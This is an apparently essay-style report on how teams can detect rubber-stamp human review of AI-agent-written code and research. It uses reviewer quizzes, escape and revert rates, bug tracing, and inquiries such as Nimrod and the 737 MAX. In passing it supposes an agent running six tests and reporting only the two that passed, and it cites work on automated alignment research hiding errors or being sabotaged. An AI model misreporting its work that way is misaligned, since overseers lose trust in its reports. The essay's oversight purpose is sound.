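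The simplest way to select approvals for questioning is for software to choose at random after each one, so that reviewers can't tell from the review page which will be selected. Suppose a reviewer approves 20 changes a week and each has an independent 5% chance of selection. The reviewer will face one question a week on average. About 36% of weeks will have no questions, but fewer than 2% of four-week periods will have none. A fixed quota of one question a week would be worse, because someone questioned on Monday could approve the rest of that week's changes without reading them.

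Reviewers can easily fake delays and comments, so questioning them only about quick or silent approvals wouldn't work. The team can question them more often about risky changes, perhaps 10% of those that handle payments and 2% of the rest, as long as every approval has some chance of selection. To estimate how often reviewers understand what they approve overall, the team should then give each answer about a non-payment change five times the weight of an answer about a payment change.

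The test also has to prevent reviewers from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings in a second pilot, about 25% still did, and some used it for the quiz. In a third pilot, participants scrolled between questions to find clues to the answers. Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms, checked screen recordings and split the quiz across several pages.

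Recording employees' screens would be intrusive, so it is probably better for a colleague to ask the questions in a short conversation. The colleague can also follow up on an answer that sounds like the agent's description. If the questions are multiple choice, the team should first give them to someone who hasn't seen the code. Balepur and colleagues did this with two students, who got 38% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the wording wasn't giving the answers away.

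Testing would add noticeably to the time spent on review. Ten reviewers who each approve 20 changes a week would get about ten questions between them at the 5% rate. If each question takes the reviewer 10 minutes and a colleague 20 minutes to prepare, ask and mark, the team spends five hours a week on testing. Reading all 200 changes at nine minutes each takes 30 hours, so testing adds about a sixth. Balepur and colleagues reduced the preparation time by having a language model fill in question templates from each student's code. A person still has to check the answers, because a model that misread the code when describing it could make the same mistake in the answer key.

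A few weeks of questions can identify a serious problem. A reviewer who understands only half of what they approve has a 1 in 32 chance of answering all five questions correctly, if guessing doesn't help. One wrong answer is much weaker evidence about the reviewer, but it is enough reason to have someone else review that change.

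## Defects that surface after approval

A reviewer can answer every question about a change correctly and still miss a fault in it. If users run into that fault later, the bug report is direct evidence that review missed it. But this evidence arrives slowly and can be hard to trace to a particular approval.

The escape rate is the share of all defects found so far that were found after approval. Once every defect has been found, it equals the share that review missed. To calculate it, a team needs to know how many defects reviewers caught. A log of review comments doesn't show this directly, because a comment may be about a serious bug or a variable's name. If reviewers catch 40 defects and users find another 60, the escape rate is 60%. If the reviewers also log 40 spelling mistakes as defects, the rate falls to 43%, although users still find the same 60 defects.

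Automated tests can instead raise the escape rate. If new tests catch 30 of those 40 defects before a person sees the code, the reviewers catch only 10 and their escape rate rises to 86%, even though no more defects reach users.

Three related measures require only post-merge records. The revert rate is the share of merged changes that developers later undo. The change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a failure in service. It is one of the DORA metrics, a widely used set of software delivery measures, and *The Synthetic Engineer* gives incident and deployment logs as its source. Incidents per change is the number of outages and similar failures divided by the number of merged changes. All three depend on both the number of faults authors introduce and the number reviewers catch.

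### Waiting for users to find the faults

Suppose a batch of code contains 100 defects. Review catches 40, and users find 10 of the rest each month for six months.

| Months after approval | Caught by review | Found by users | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 43% |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | 60% |

At the end of June, a team would see an escape rate of 60% for code it approved at the start of January and 20% for code it approved at the start of June. The team might conclude that its reviewers had improved, even though they had caught 40% of the defects both times.

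The team can avoid this mistake by comparing batches at the same age, such as 90 days after approval. The comparison still depends on users finding faults at a steady pace. If the product gains customers, or the company pays for a search for security flaws, people find existing faults sooner and the rate rises even if reviewing hasn't changed.

Defects arrive less evenly than in the example. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked fixes to merged pull requests for 30 days and found that half came in the first week. It didn't count fixes made after the thirtieth day. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found little difference between AI-involved and human-written code after 7 days but clearer differences over longer periods, so a team that stopped counting after a week would have missed most of them.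 The AI-involved code was slightly more likely to need a follow-up fix and took significantly longer to stabilize.

### More changes, faster repairs and worse code

When the volume of changes rises, the share that cause incidents can fall even as users see more failures. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and has 20 incidents, a rate of 2%. If coding agents then raise the number of changes to 3,000 and incidents rise to 45, the rate falls to 1.5% even though incidents have more than doubled.

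When merges are increasing, the delay between a merge and the incidents it causes can make the incident rate look too low. If incidents typically happen two months after a merge and merges grow by 20% a month, dividing this month's incidents by this month's merges gives a rate about 31% too low. Dividing by the merges from two months earlier corrects for the delay.

Fast repairs can also hide defects. If a team used to revert 30 of every 1,000 changes, and an agent now fixes 20 of those 30 with a small follow-up change, the revert rate falls from 3% to 1%. Faults that the agent repairs before anyone notices won't appear in the incident log either. The repairs help users, but the reviewers still approved 30 faulty changes, so a flat revert rate like the one at He and colleagues' company is weak evidence of how well review is working.

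Worse code has the opposite effect. If reviewers catch 40% of faults and the share of faulty changes rises from 5% to 10%, escaped faults double from 30 to 60 per 1,000 changes. Reverts and incidents per change would probably double too, even though the reviewers are as good as before. The escape rate would eventually settle at 60% in both cases, unless the new faults are harder to spot.

### Comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes

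A team can use unreviewed changes to estimate how faulty the work was before review. Suppose 1,000 unreviewed changes lead to 50 later defects, while 1,000 reviewed changes of similar risk lead to 30. Review has stopped about 40% of the faults. If the code becomes twice as faulty, the counts rise to 100 and 60, and the estimate is still 40%. If the reviewers stop reading, the two groups will have about the same number of defects.

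It is hard to find reviewed and unreviewed changes of similar risk, since teams usually skip review where they expect few problems. Meta, for example, lets an automated system called RADAR handle changes rated low-risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that developers reverted these changes a third as often as others. Because the changes were selected for low risk, their lower revert rate doesn't show that human review causes mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found signs that open-source projects also choose what to review by risk.

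A fair comparison should match changes by author, size, purpose and the part of the codebase they affect, and ideally by the number of commits (saved steps) in the pull request. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same project, agents' pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

Missing records also make the comparison less reliable. Duma and colleagues warn that a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving a record. If someone had read half of the 1,000 "unreviewed" changes in the example, that group would have 40 later defects instead of 50, and review would appear to stop only 25% of faults.

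A comparison by He and colleagues of AI-labelled changes with others by the same author shows why measuring a second outcome is useful, though it doesn't separate reviewed from unreviewed work. The author opened a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-labelled change, against a base rate of 45.5%. But the author also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, because people who had just merged AI-labelled code were busier in general. The remaining difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

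The 45.5% also shows how loosely this method connects a fix to an earlier change. He and his colleagues had no record of which files each change touched, so they counted any fix by the same author in the same codebase. They describe the result as suggestive.

A team could test much more reliably whether review prevents problems by merging a random sample of low-risk changes without review and comparing them with similar changes that were reviewed. It shouldn't do this with risky changes, such as code that handles payments, but it could randomly assign a second reviewer to some of those and see whether they cause fewer problems later.

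### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

These comparisons require working out which change introduced each bug. The usual automated method is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It finds the lines that a bug fix deleted or altered, then uses the project's history to attribute the bug to the earlier change that last touched those lines. If a fix replaces a line that miscalculates a discount, and that line came from a pull request merged in March, SZZ attributes the bug to the March pull request.

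The basic version of SZZ blames the last change to the line that a fix replaces, even if that change only re-indented it. It can also blame the wrong change when a fix includes unrelated tidying. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) give the example of a function that never checks its input. The fix adds a check and deletes nothing, so SZZ has no old line to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) notes that the method also can't find a faulty change that only removed lines.

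Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, tested SZZ tools, which trace a bug fix back to the change that caused the bug. They collected 1,115 bug fixes in which the developer had named that change. Basic SZZ found 69% of the bug-causing changes, but only 39% of the changes it flagged had caused the bug. A stricter version, which flags only the most recent candidate, found 57% of the bug-causing changes, and 66% of the changes it flagged were correct.

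AI agents are better than earlier methods at finding the change that introduced a bug. Risse and Böhme's agent picks short pieces of text from the fix and searches for them in the history of the affected files. On Linux kernel bugs, it had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and both wrong and missed identifications lower the score. The 2005 method scored 0.54 and the best method from 2025 scored 0.64. An earlier version of the agent scored 0.77 on the same kernel bugs but only 0.60 on a set from Apache projects, so the kernel result may not carry over to a team's own code.

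Errors in tracing bugs to their causes tend to make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose AI agents write 20% of a project's changes and cause 40% of its bugs. If tracing blames the right change for 39% of the bugs and a random change for the rest, it will attribute only 28% of the bugs to the agents. The errors may also not be random. If agents often leave out checks for unusual input, SZZ will miss those bugs.

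An easier solution is to ask the person who fixes a bug to name the change that caused it. Linux kernel developers have done this since 2013 by adding a "Fixes:" line to their patches.

### Older research on review and defects

A later study weakens McIntosh and colleagues' finding that components with more undiscussed changes had more defects after release. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Krutauz, Dey and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and then on Google's Chrome browser. Models without any review measures explained the defects at least as well as models with them. The apparent effect of review varied between releases and depended on which of several overlapping measures the researchers kept.

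A component's earlier defects, size and authorship predicted later defects much better than review measures did. Krutauz and colleagues also found that undiscussed changes tended to be in files that already had many defects. A lack of discussion may therefore indicate defect-prone code without causing the defects. They discussed their results with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional measures.

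Other studies are more favourable to review. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a study in which projects that reviewed more of their code and discussed it more had fewer issues, including security issues. It also cites evidence that defects are more likely when reviewers are inexperienced or don't know the project well. But the teams in these studies also chose how to review, so it is just as hard to separate cause from effect.

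Krutauz and colleagues' result doesn't show that review is useless, because Chrome requires a review of every change and so has no unreviewed changes for comparison. Reviewers may also discuss a change at length because it worries them, in which case good reviewing would be associated with more defects.

### What happens to AI-written code after merging

Independent studies disagree about whether AI-written code causes more trouble after approval. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined merged pull requests in public projects with at least 500 stars. They found that 22.9% of agents' pull requests were followed within 30 days by a fix to one of the same files. Two of the researchers then judged a sample of these fixes by hand, and a language model judged the rest. Only 4.5% of the pull requests had introduced a defect that one of these fixes repaired, so counting every fix to the same files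 would have overstated the defect rate about fivefold.

Over the same period in 2025, confirmed fixes followed 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of humans'. Within the same project, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans' (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This comparison did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the task.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts over 90 days in data from the same public collection. Developers reverted 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those by humans and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. Yet in Takerngsaksiri's data, Codex had the highest rate of confirmed fixes of the five agents, at 5.5%.

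Both results could be true if developers tend to repair Codex's mistakes instead of undoing its changes. But Kraishan's comparison also has problems. Kraishan identified reverts from the wording of later commits to the most heavily edited file in each pull request, so the count might include reverts of somebody else's work. At least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes came from projects that supplied no human changes for comparison, so Codex may have had easier projects.

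*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at individual commits and found much lower revert rates. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, an open-source agent, the rates were 1.38% for the agent and 1.03% for humans. The human rate in Kraishan's study is about seven times as high as the 1.6% here, so revert rates from different studies aren't comparable.

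The same paper traced bugs that people had fixed and found that Claude Code had made the previous change to the affected file only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. But the analysis left out bugs that agents fixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of confirmed fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent, so the tracing may have missed most of the agents' mistakes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also traced bugs and found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than humans' to have introduced one, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

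Some researchers run automated code checkers instead of waiting for users to find defects. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) ran them immediately before and after AI-written commits in over 6,000 codebases to see which problems each commit added. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a similar method on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Some agents seemed to introduce more problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared after allowing for the size of the changes. The paper concludes that merging is not a reliable sign of quality. However, many of the problems that checkers report would never affect a user, and checkers can miss well-formed code that does the wrong thing.

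These studies suggest that agents' changes in 2025 needed somewhat more repair in some projects. They are weak evidence about review itself, because the code may have been worse to begin with, or reviewers may have read it less carefully.

### Figures from companies with something to sell

Vendors report much larger problems. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work and managing coding agents, analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers for *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and bugs per developer by 54%. Faros did not adjust these figures for the size of pull requests, which grew by 51.3%. The comparison also can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes between those quarters.

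The figures are also inconsistent with each other. Faros reports that monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. That would require the number of pull requests to fall by more than half, but merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. The measures may cover different sets of companies, since Faros included any measure with data from at least six companies.

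In *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), Faros gives later figures that are almost the reverse. Incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5%, while monthly incidents rose by 125.4%. If both figures cover the same teams, the number of pull requests roughly doubled, which would explain the difference. Faros suggests that individual changes may have become safer than in the earlier data. But the increase in bugs per pull request went from 28.7% in the first report to 43.9% in the second, which is evidence against this.

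Faros argues that the cause is poor authoring, not poor review, and recommends fixing code as agents generate it, which its products are meant to help do. Its data can't show this, because the number of pull requests merged without any review also rose, by 31.3% in the first report and 76.3% in the second. Faros also advertises a test in which an AI reviewer examined 28 pull requests that human reviewers had already approved and reported critical problems in all of them. If those reports were correct, Faros also has a problem with human review.

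Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports a New Relic study which found that AI-generated code introduces close to twice as many critical problems in operation as peer-reviewed human code. Faros describes the study as a survey of 200 technology leaders, so the figure probably reflects what they believe, not a count of failures. New Relic also sells tools for monitoring software in use, and the finding gives companies a reason to buy them.

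The comparison also mixes up who wrote the code with how carefully it was reviewed. In the same survey, 62% said their teams often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line, so New Relic was comparing reviewed human code with AI code that often hadn't had the same scrutiny. The missing review could explain some or all of the difference. The leaders had few doubts about AI code at the point of review, when 94% rated it better than human code.

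Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, finds it persuasive that organisations with competing commercial interests report the same decline in quality, but those organisations all benefit when customers worry about quality. Osmani also writes that the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%, but those figures are the increases in bugs per developer that Faros reported in two separate datasets.

### How much escaped defects can settle

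Defects found after approval can eventually show that a review process has failed. If reviewed changes cause as many problems as similar unreviewed ones, the reviewers were stopping very little. This comparison takes a lot of data because most changes are sound. Telling a 5% defect rate from a 3% rate, with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, requires about 1,500 changes in each group. A team that merges 100 reviewed and 100 unreviewed changes a week would need 15 weeks to collect them, and then months more for the defects to appear.

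A team can learn sooner from a single serious defect by going back to the change that caused it and asking whether a reviewer should have stopped it under the standard in force. Faults look obvious in hindsight, so a fairer test is to give the original change to several engineers who haven't heard about the incident. If most of them spot the fault, the reviewer probably didn't read the change properly. If none do, the team may need better tests more than it needs more careful reviewers.

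A low defect count soon after approval doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors. In the example with 100 defects, users had found only 10 of the 60 escaped defects after a month, so the escape rate looked excellent. A team that can't wait six months for the rest to surface can plant errors in the review queue and learn within days whether reviewers catch them.

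## Inquiries that found technical sign-off had become nominal

An official inquiry after a disaster can question the people who approved the work and compare their answers with the documents they had. Inquiries into a British military aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX, American home repossessions and the Grenfell Tower fire, none of which concerned AI-written work, all found approvals that meant much less than they appeared to. In some cases people signed without checking, and in others the approver lacked information that a careful reading of the file would not have supplied.

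### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air and exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Most likely, fuel overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The Defence Secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, came out in 2009.

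Much of it concerns the Nimrod's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, identified and assessed the aircraft's hazards, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed the work. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, so its signature should have meant that someone outside both organisations had checked BAE's work.

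Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". A hazard could carry both labels, so between 40% and 70% were unfinished. Hazard H73, which included the duct that later ignited the fuel, carried both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were unfinished.

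QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team hadn't read them carefully either, and it later rated the fire risk from H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

QinetiQ's approval is a very clear case of nominal review, because it gave that approval without opening the report and so could not have found any faults in it. The project team's approval is harder to classify, because the team did consider the remaining hazards, but on a basis that Haddon-Cave called inadequate and unrealistic.

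Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is evidence of safety, but the early years were weak evidence about the risk in 2006 because the aircraft and its use had changed since then. The manufacturer added part of the hot-air ducting in about 1979 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the RAF began using the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s.

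There were also warnings. Crews and engineers had seen fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1998 report described a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the fleet. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base might have connected some of these warnings with the hazards on BAE's list. But they had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed.

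Audits of military safety cases were unlikely to expose the problem because they tended to examine the process and not the substance. A former railway inspector had already made a similar complaint about railway audits to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that they "tended to chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground. An auditor working that way would have found QinetiQ's signature in place and not investigated further.

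In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures, and apologised for them. Its first response was more guarded, saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ appointed a former High Court judge to oversee its own investigation, as *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ* (2009) records. The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations.

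### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Congress mandated a programme under which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers do part of the certification of their own aircraft, according to Good Morning America. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives do this work on the FAA's behalf. Their approval has to substitute for the FAA's judgement, although Boeing pays their salaries.

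Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020 after an 18-month investigation, blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

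Internal Boeing records in the committee's evidence showed that one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to share this result with the FAA or its customers, but called withholding it "inconceivable and inexcusable".

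The committee also documented several cases in which authorised representatives failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

That representative had evidently examined the work and found something wrong, so that review was not a rubber stamp. The FAA's approval was closer to nominal, because it rested partly on conclusions that the agency lacked the information to question. People at Boeing could see the signs, but an FAA official could have read every page Boeing submitted without seeing them.

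The committee described the 737 MAX as "compliant", meaning that it met the certification rules. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the problem was that it was "compliant and not safe". Most passengers would take the certificate to mean that the plane was safe. A reviewer who honestly checks work only against a written standard can miss that the standard is inadequate.

Boeing said that it had cooperated fully with the committee and had learned hard lessons from its mistakes. Shepardson (2020) notes in *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* that the findings came from the committee's Democratic majority. Some of the broader judgements may therefore reflect one party's view of regulation, but the simulator result does not.

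### Thousands of sworn statements

In many American states, a lender has to go to court to repossess a home. It supports its claim with an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone who says they personally know the facts. A notary confirms who signed it. When repossessions surged after the 2007 housing crash, some employees of companies that manage mortgages signed these affidavits in bulk, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

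The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* explains how depositions raised doubts about whether people who signed foreclosure documents knew what they had sworn to. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. If he did nothing else for 22 eight-hour days, he had about a minute for each, which is longer than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors averaged per denial but still very little time to check a debt against the borrower's records.

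Bank regulators then looked at the whole industry. Examiners interviewed staff and reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files, according to the FDIC (2011), which insures American bank deposits. The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), a joint report by the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, found that people who signed affidavits often had not checked the documents themselves, or did not know as much as they claimed under oath. It also found that the companies had too few staff for the increased volume.

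The companies could have noticed this from their own staffing and workload figures, but judges saw only the affidavits filed in their own courts and couldn't easily tell how many more the same person had signed elsewhere. In July 2011 testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, the Federal Reserve reported that the companies' internal audits and self-assessments had failed to identify specific weaknesses. It also criticised the companies for putting timeliness ahead of quality and workload monitoring.

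Most of the borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their payments, so the affidavits were often right about the debt. The examiners also found some repossessions that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy. A signer who checked each case would have confirmed most of them and stopped a few, but a judge who relied on the affidavits could not tell which ones should have been stopped.

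In early October 2010, Bank of America said it would halt court repossessions while it reviewed its policies and procedures. On 18 October, it announced that it had found no problems but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits anyway, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General (2012), which investigates matters involving the US housing department. Resubmitting so many sworn statements suggests that the bank was not fully confident in the originals, though it may have been acting out of caution. It also limited the investigators' access to employees and information.

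### Certificates and checks at Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017 after spreading through cladding from a recent refurbishment. Two approvals should have helped keep unsafe cladding off the building: a product certificate for the panels, and approval of the refurbishment by the local council's building control department.

The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which assesses building products, issued the panels' certificate in January 2008. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, the manufacturer, Arconic, sent a copy to the cladding contractor in April 2014 to support the use of its panels. The cladding contractor passed it on to the main contractor and the architects.

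The certificate applied to panels after a fabricator had shaped them for fixing to a wall. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry saw no evidence that anyone had tested the panels to British or European fire standards as they left Arconic's factory. It also found that Arconic had concealed how dangerous the panels were when folded into cassettes, the form the contractor installed at Grenfell. Designers could therefore be reassured by a genuine certificate without learning of that danger.

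The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the council's building control approval did not do its job of catching mistakes in the design or choice of materials before work began. The completed walls did not meet the Building Regulations' requirement to adequately resist the spread of fire.

The Inquiry also examined how LABC, which represents council building control departments, assessed products for its own approval scheme. A council officer, Mr Jones, agreed to do one of these assessments partly because he knew there would be a second check. But Barry Turner, who did the second-level reviews, said he would probably not have looked beyond the BBA certificate. In practice, LABC relied completely on BBA certificates and expected councils assessing products to do the same. So two people could approve a product without either checking whether the certificate was right.

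Two code reviewers who start from the same AI review are in a similar position. Anyone who compared LABC's own service manual with the purpose of the second review could have noticed that LABC relied on certificates.

Arconic denied selling an unsafe product. Kensington and Chelsea Council, whose building control department had approved the refurbishment, accepted the Inquiry's findings and apologised.

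### Which signs came early

The table compares what each approval should have meant with what the inquiries found.

| Case | What the approval should have meant | What happened | Main evidence | Who could have seen the signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | An independent adviser had checked the hazard analysis | The adviser signed without reading BAE's reports | Hazard records and accounts of the handover meetings | BAE, the project team and QinetiQ |
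| 737 MAX | Boeing staff had applied the FAA's judgement | Some safety concerns never reached the FAA | Boeing's internal records | Boeing staff and managers |
| Robo-signing | The signer knew the facts of the case | Employees signed in bulk, often without checking | Sworn testimony and about 2,800 files | The mortgage companies |
| Grenfell | The cladding was suitable and the design complied | Approvers relied on a certificate and missed the danger | Test records, manuals and witnesses | Arconic, LABC and the council |

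The simplest early indicator for the Nimrod was the number of unfinished hazard assessments, which someone could have counted in 2004 without knowing anything about fuel or hot-air ducts. Software teams can likewise count unanswered review comments, skipped tests and notes such as "needs further work" in changes that reviewers have approved. Some unfinished items are harmless, but the approver should be able to explain why.

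A record of which documents QinetiQ's staff had opened would have shown that they hadn't read the reports. So would asking the adviser which hazards were still open, since the adviser didn't know. The number of affidavits each person signed was enough to justify a closer look, even without measuring how long each signature took.

The approval rate would have been useless for the Nimrod, because QinetiQ approved only one safety case. A planted error might have worked. If the ministry had added an obvious false hazard to BAE's reports, an adviser who hadn't opened them could not have objected to it. But tampering with a safety document is risky, and asking the adviser a question would have revealed the same thing more easily.

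None of these indicators would have helped the FAA much, because Boeing had not passed on relevant information. A better check would have compared the concerns that Boeing's representatives raised internally with those that reached the regulator. A reviewer of AI-written work who sees only the agent's final report has the same problem, since the agent may have run six tests and reported only the two that passed. To catch this, someone needs access to the full record of what the agent ran and enough time to look through it.

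In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. It disclosed that it had used a language model to help prepare the report. The invented references are good evidence that nobody at Deloitte had checked every reference, but the refund doesn't establish who approved the report or how much of it they had read. An inquiry can answer those questions, but governments seldom set one up over a few false references.

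### Hindsight and the failures nobody investigates

Investigators in an inquiry already know that something went wrong, and often have a good idea of where. By the time Haddon-Cave examined the Nimrod's hazards, everyone knew that H73 was the important one, but in 2004 it was one entry on a long list. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, made this point at the inquest. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he said that if the team had known then what it knew now, it would not have passed the aircraft as safe to fly.

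That defence may be fair for some of the project team's judgements, but it is a poor one for QinetiQ's signature, because its staff knew without hindsight that they hadn't read the reports. Inquiries are generally more convincing about what a signer did than about what a careful signer would have found. Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. He may well be right, but only a blind re-examination of the 2004 documents could test that claim fairly.

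Inquiries can also blame the wrong people. The website *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* complains that those named in the Nimrod Review had no right of reply. It also argues that Haddon-Cave ignored evidence of systemic failures going back to the mid-1980s and so held later officers responsible for problems they had inherited. This is a campaigner's account, and Haddon-Cave did trace the aircraft's design flaws back to about 1969. But the starting date an inquiry chooses affects who appears responsible for the decline in oversight.

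A harder problem is that inquiries study only failures. Suppose 1,000 aircraft and other systems each have a safety case, four end in disaster, and in all four the independent adviser had not read the reports. If advisers also failed to read the reports for 196 of the systems that stayed safe, then 2% of the systems with unread reports (4 of 200) ended in disaster. If they failed to read them for only four of the systems that stayed safe, half did. Inquiries into the four disasters would find the same thing in both situations.

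Haddon-Cave's findings suggest that many of the signs were common. He listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general, including excessive length, routine outsourcing and audits that looked only at process. Most military equipment with such a safety case presumably never had an accident like the Nimrod fire. The shortcomings may still raise the risk, but a manager who treated each one as a sign of imminent disaster would usually be wrong.

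This limits what inquiries can prove about harm more than what they can prove about review. QinetiQ's sign-off would have been just as nominal if the Nimrod had flown safely until it retired. To learn how often nominal sign-off leads to harm, investigators also need to examine approvals that nobody has complained about. The bank regulators came closest when they reviewed a large sample of foreclosure files, so they could report both that signers had often checked nothing and that most of the borrowers were behind on their payments.

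## Detecting nominal review of research that cannot be quickly checked

A wrong research conclusion seldom causes a crash or a fire, so there may never be an inquiry into who approved it. Other researchers can build on it for years before anyone repeats the work, and some work is never repeated. The escape rate counts only the faults that somebody finds, so it is nearly useless here.

Other signs of nominal review are also less reliable for this kind of research. Reviewers can't run a test suite to establish why a language model behaves as it does, the way a software team can run one on a changed program. Long review times are weaker evidence of careful review, because a reviewer may spend three hours on only the parts of a paper that are easy to check. Planted errors work well for testing whether reviewers catch a wrong number, but faults in framing and inference are harder to plant because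 experts may disagree about whether they are faults.

Two papers written by AI agents contain good examples. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question called for an alarm that goes off when a model that predicts from tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The conclusion wouldn't follow even if every number in the agent's paper were correct.

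The other agent studied whether changes to a language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can control its personality. It trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with that trait. David Africa, another of the original authors, called this measure "weak and potentially circular", since training on such text could by itself make the listed words more frequent. Repeating the experiment exactly would give the same misleading result.

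Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI runs this research, the results could look compelling while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. People would then trust a system that isn't safe. They argue that this could happen even if the AI doesn't sabotage the work.

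### Mathematics with and without a checker

By contrast, software can check a mathematical proof once someone has written it in a formal language. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

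For those results, approving the proof without reading it does little harm, because the software has checked each step. A reviewer still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, which is a much shorter task. If the paper claims a result for all whole numbers and the Lean version covers only even ones, the software will accept the proof, but the paper's claim will remain unproven. Mathematicians also still have to assess each result's assumptions and significance, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out.

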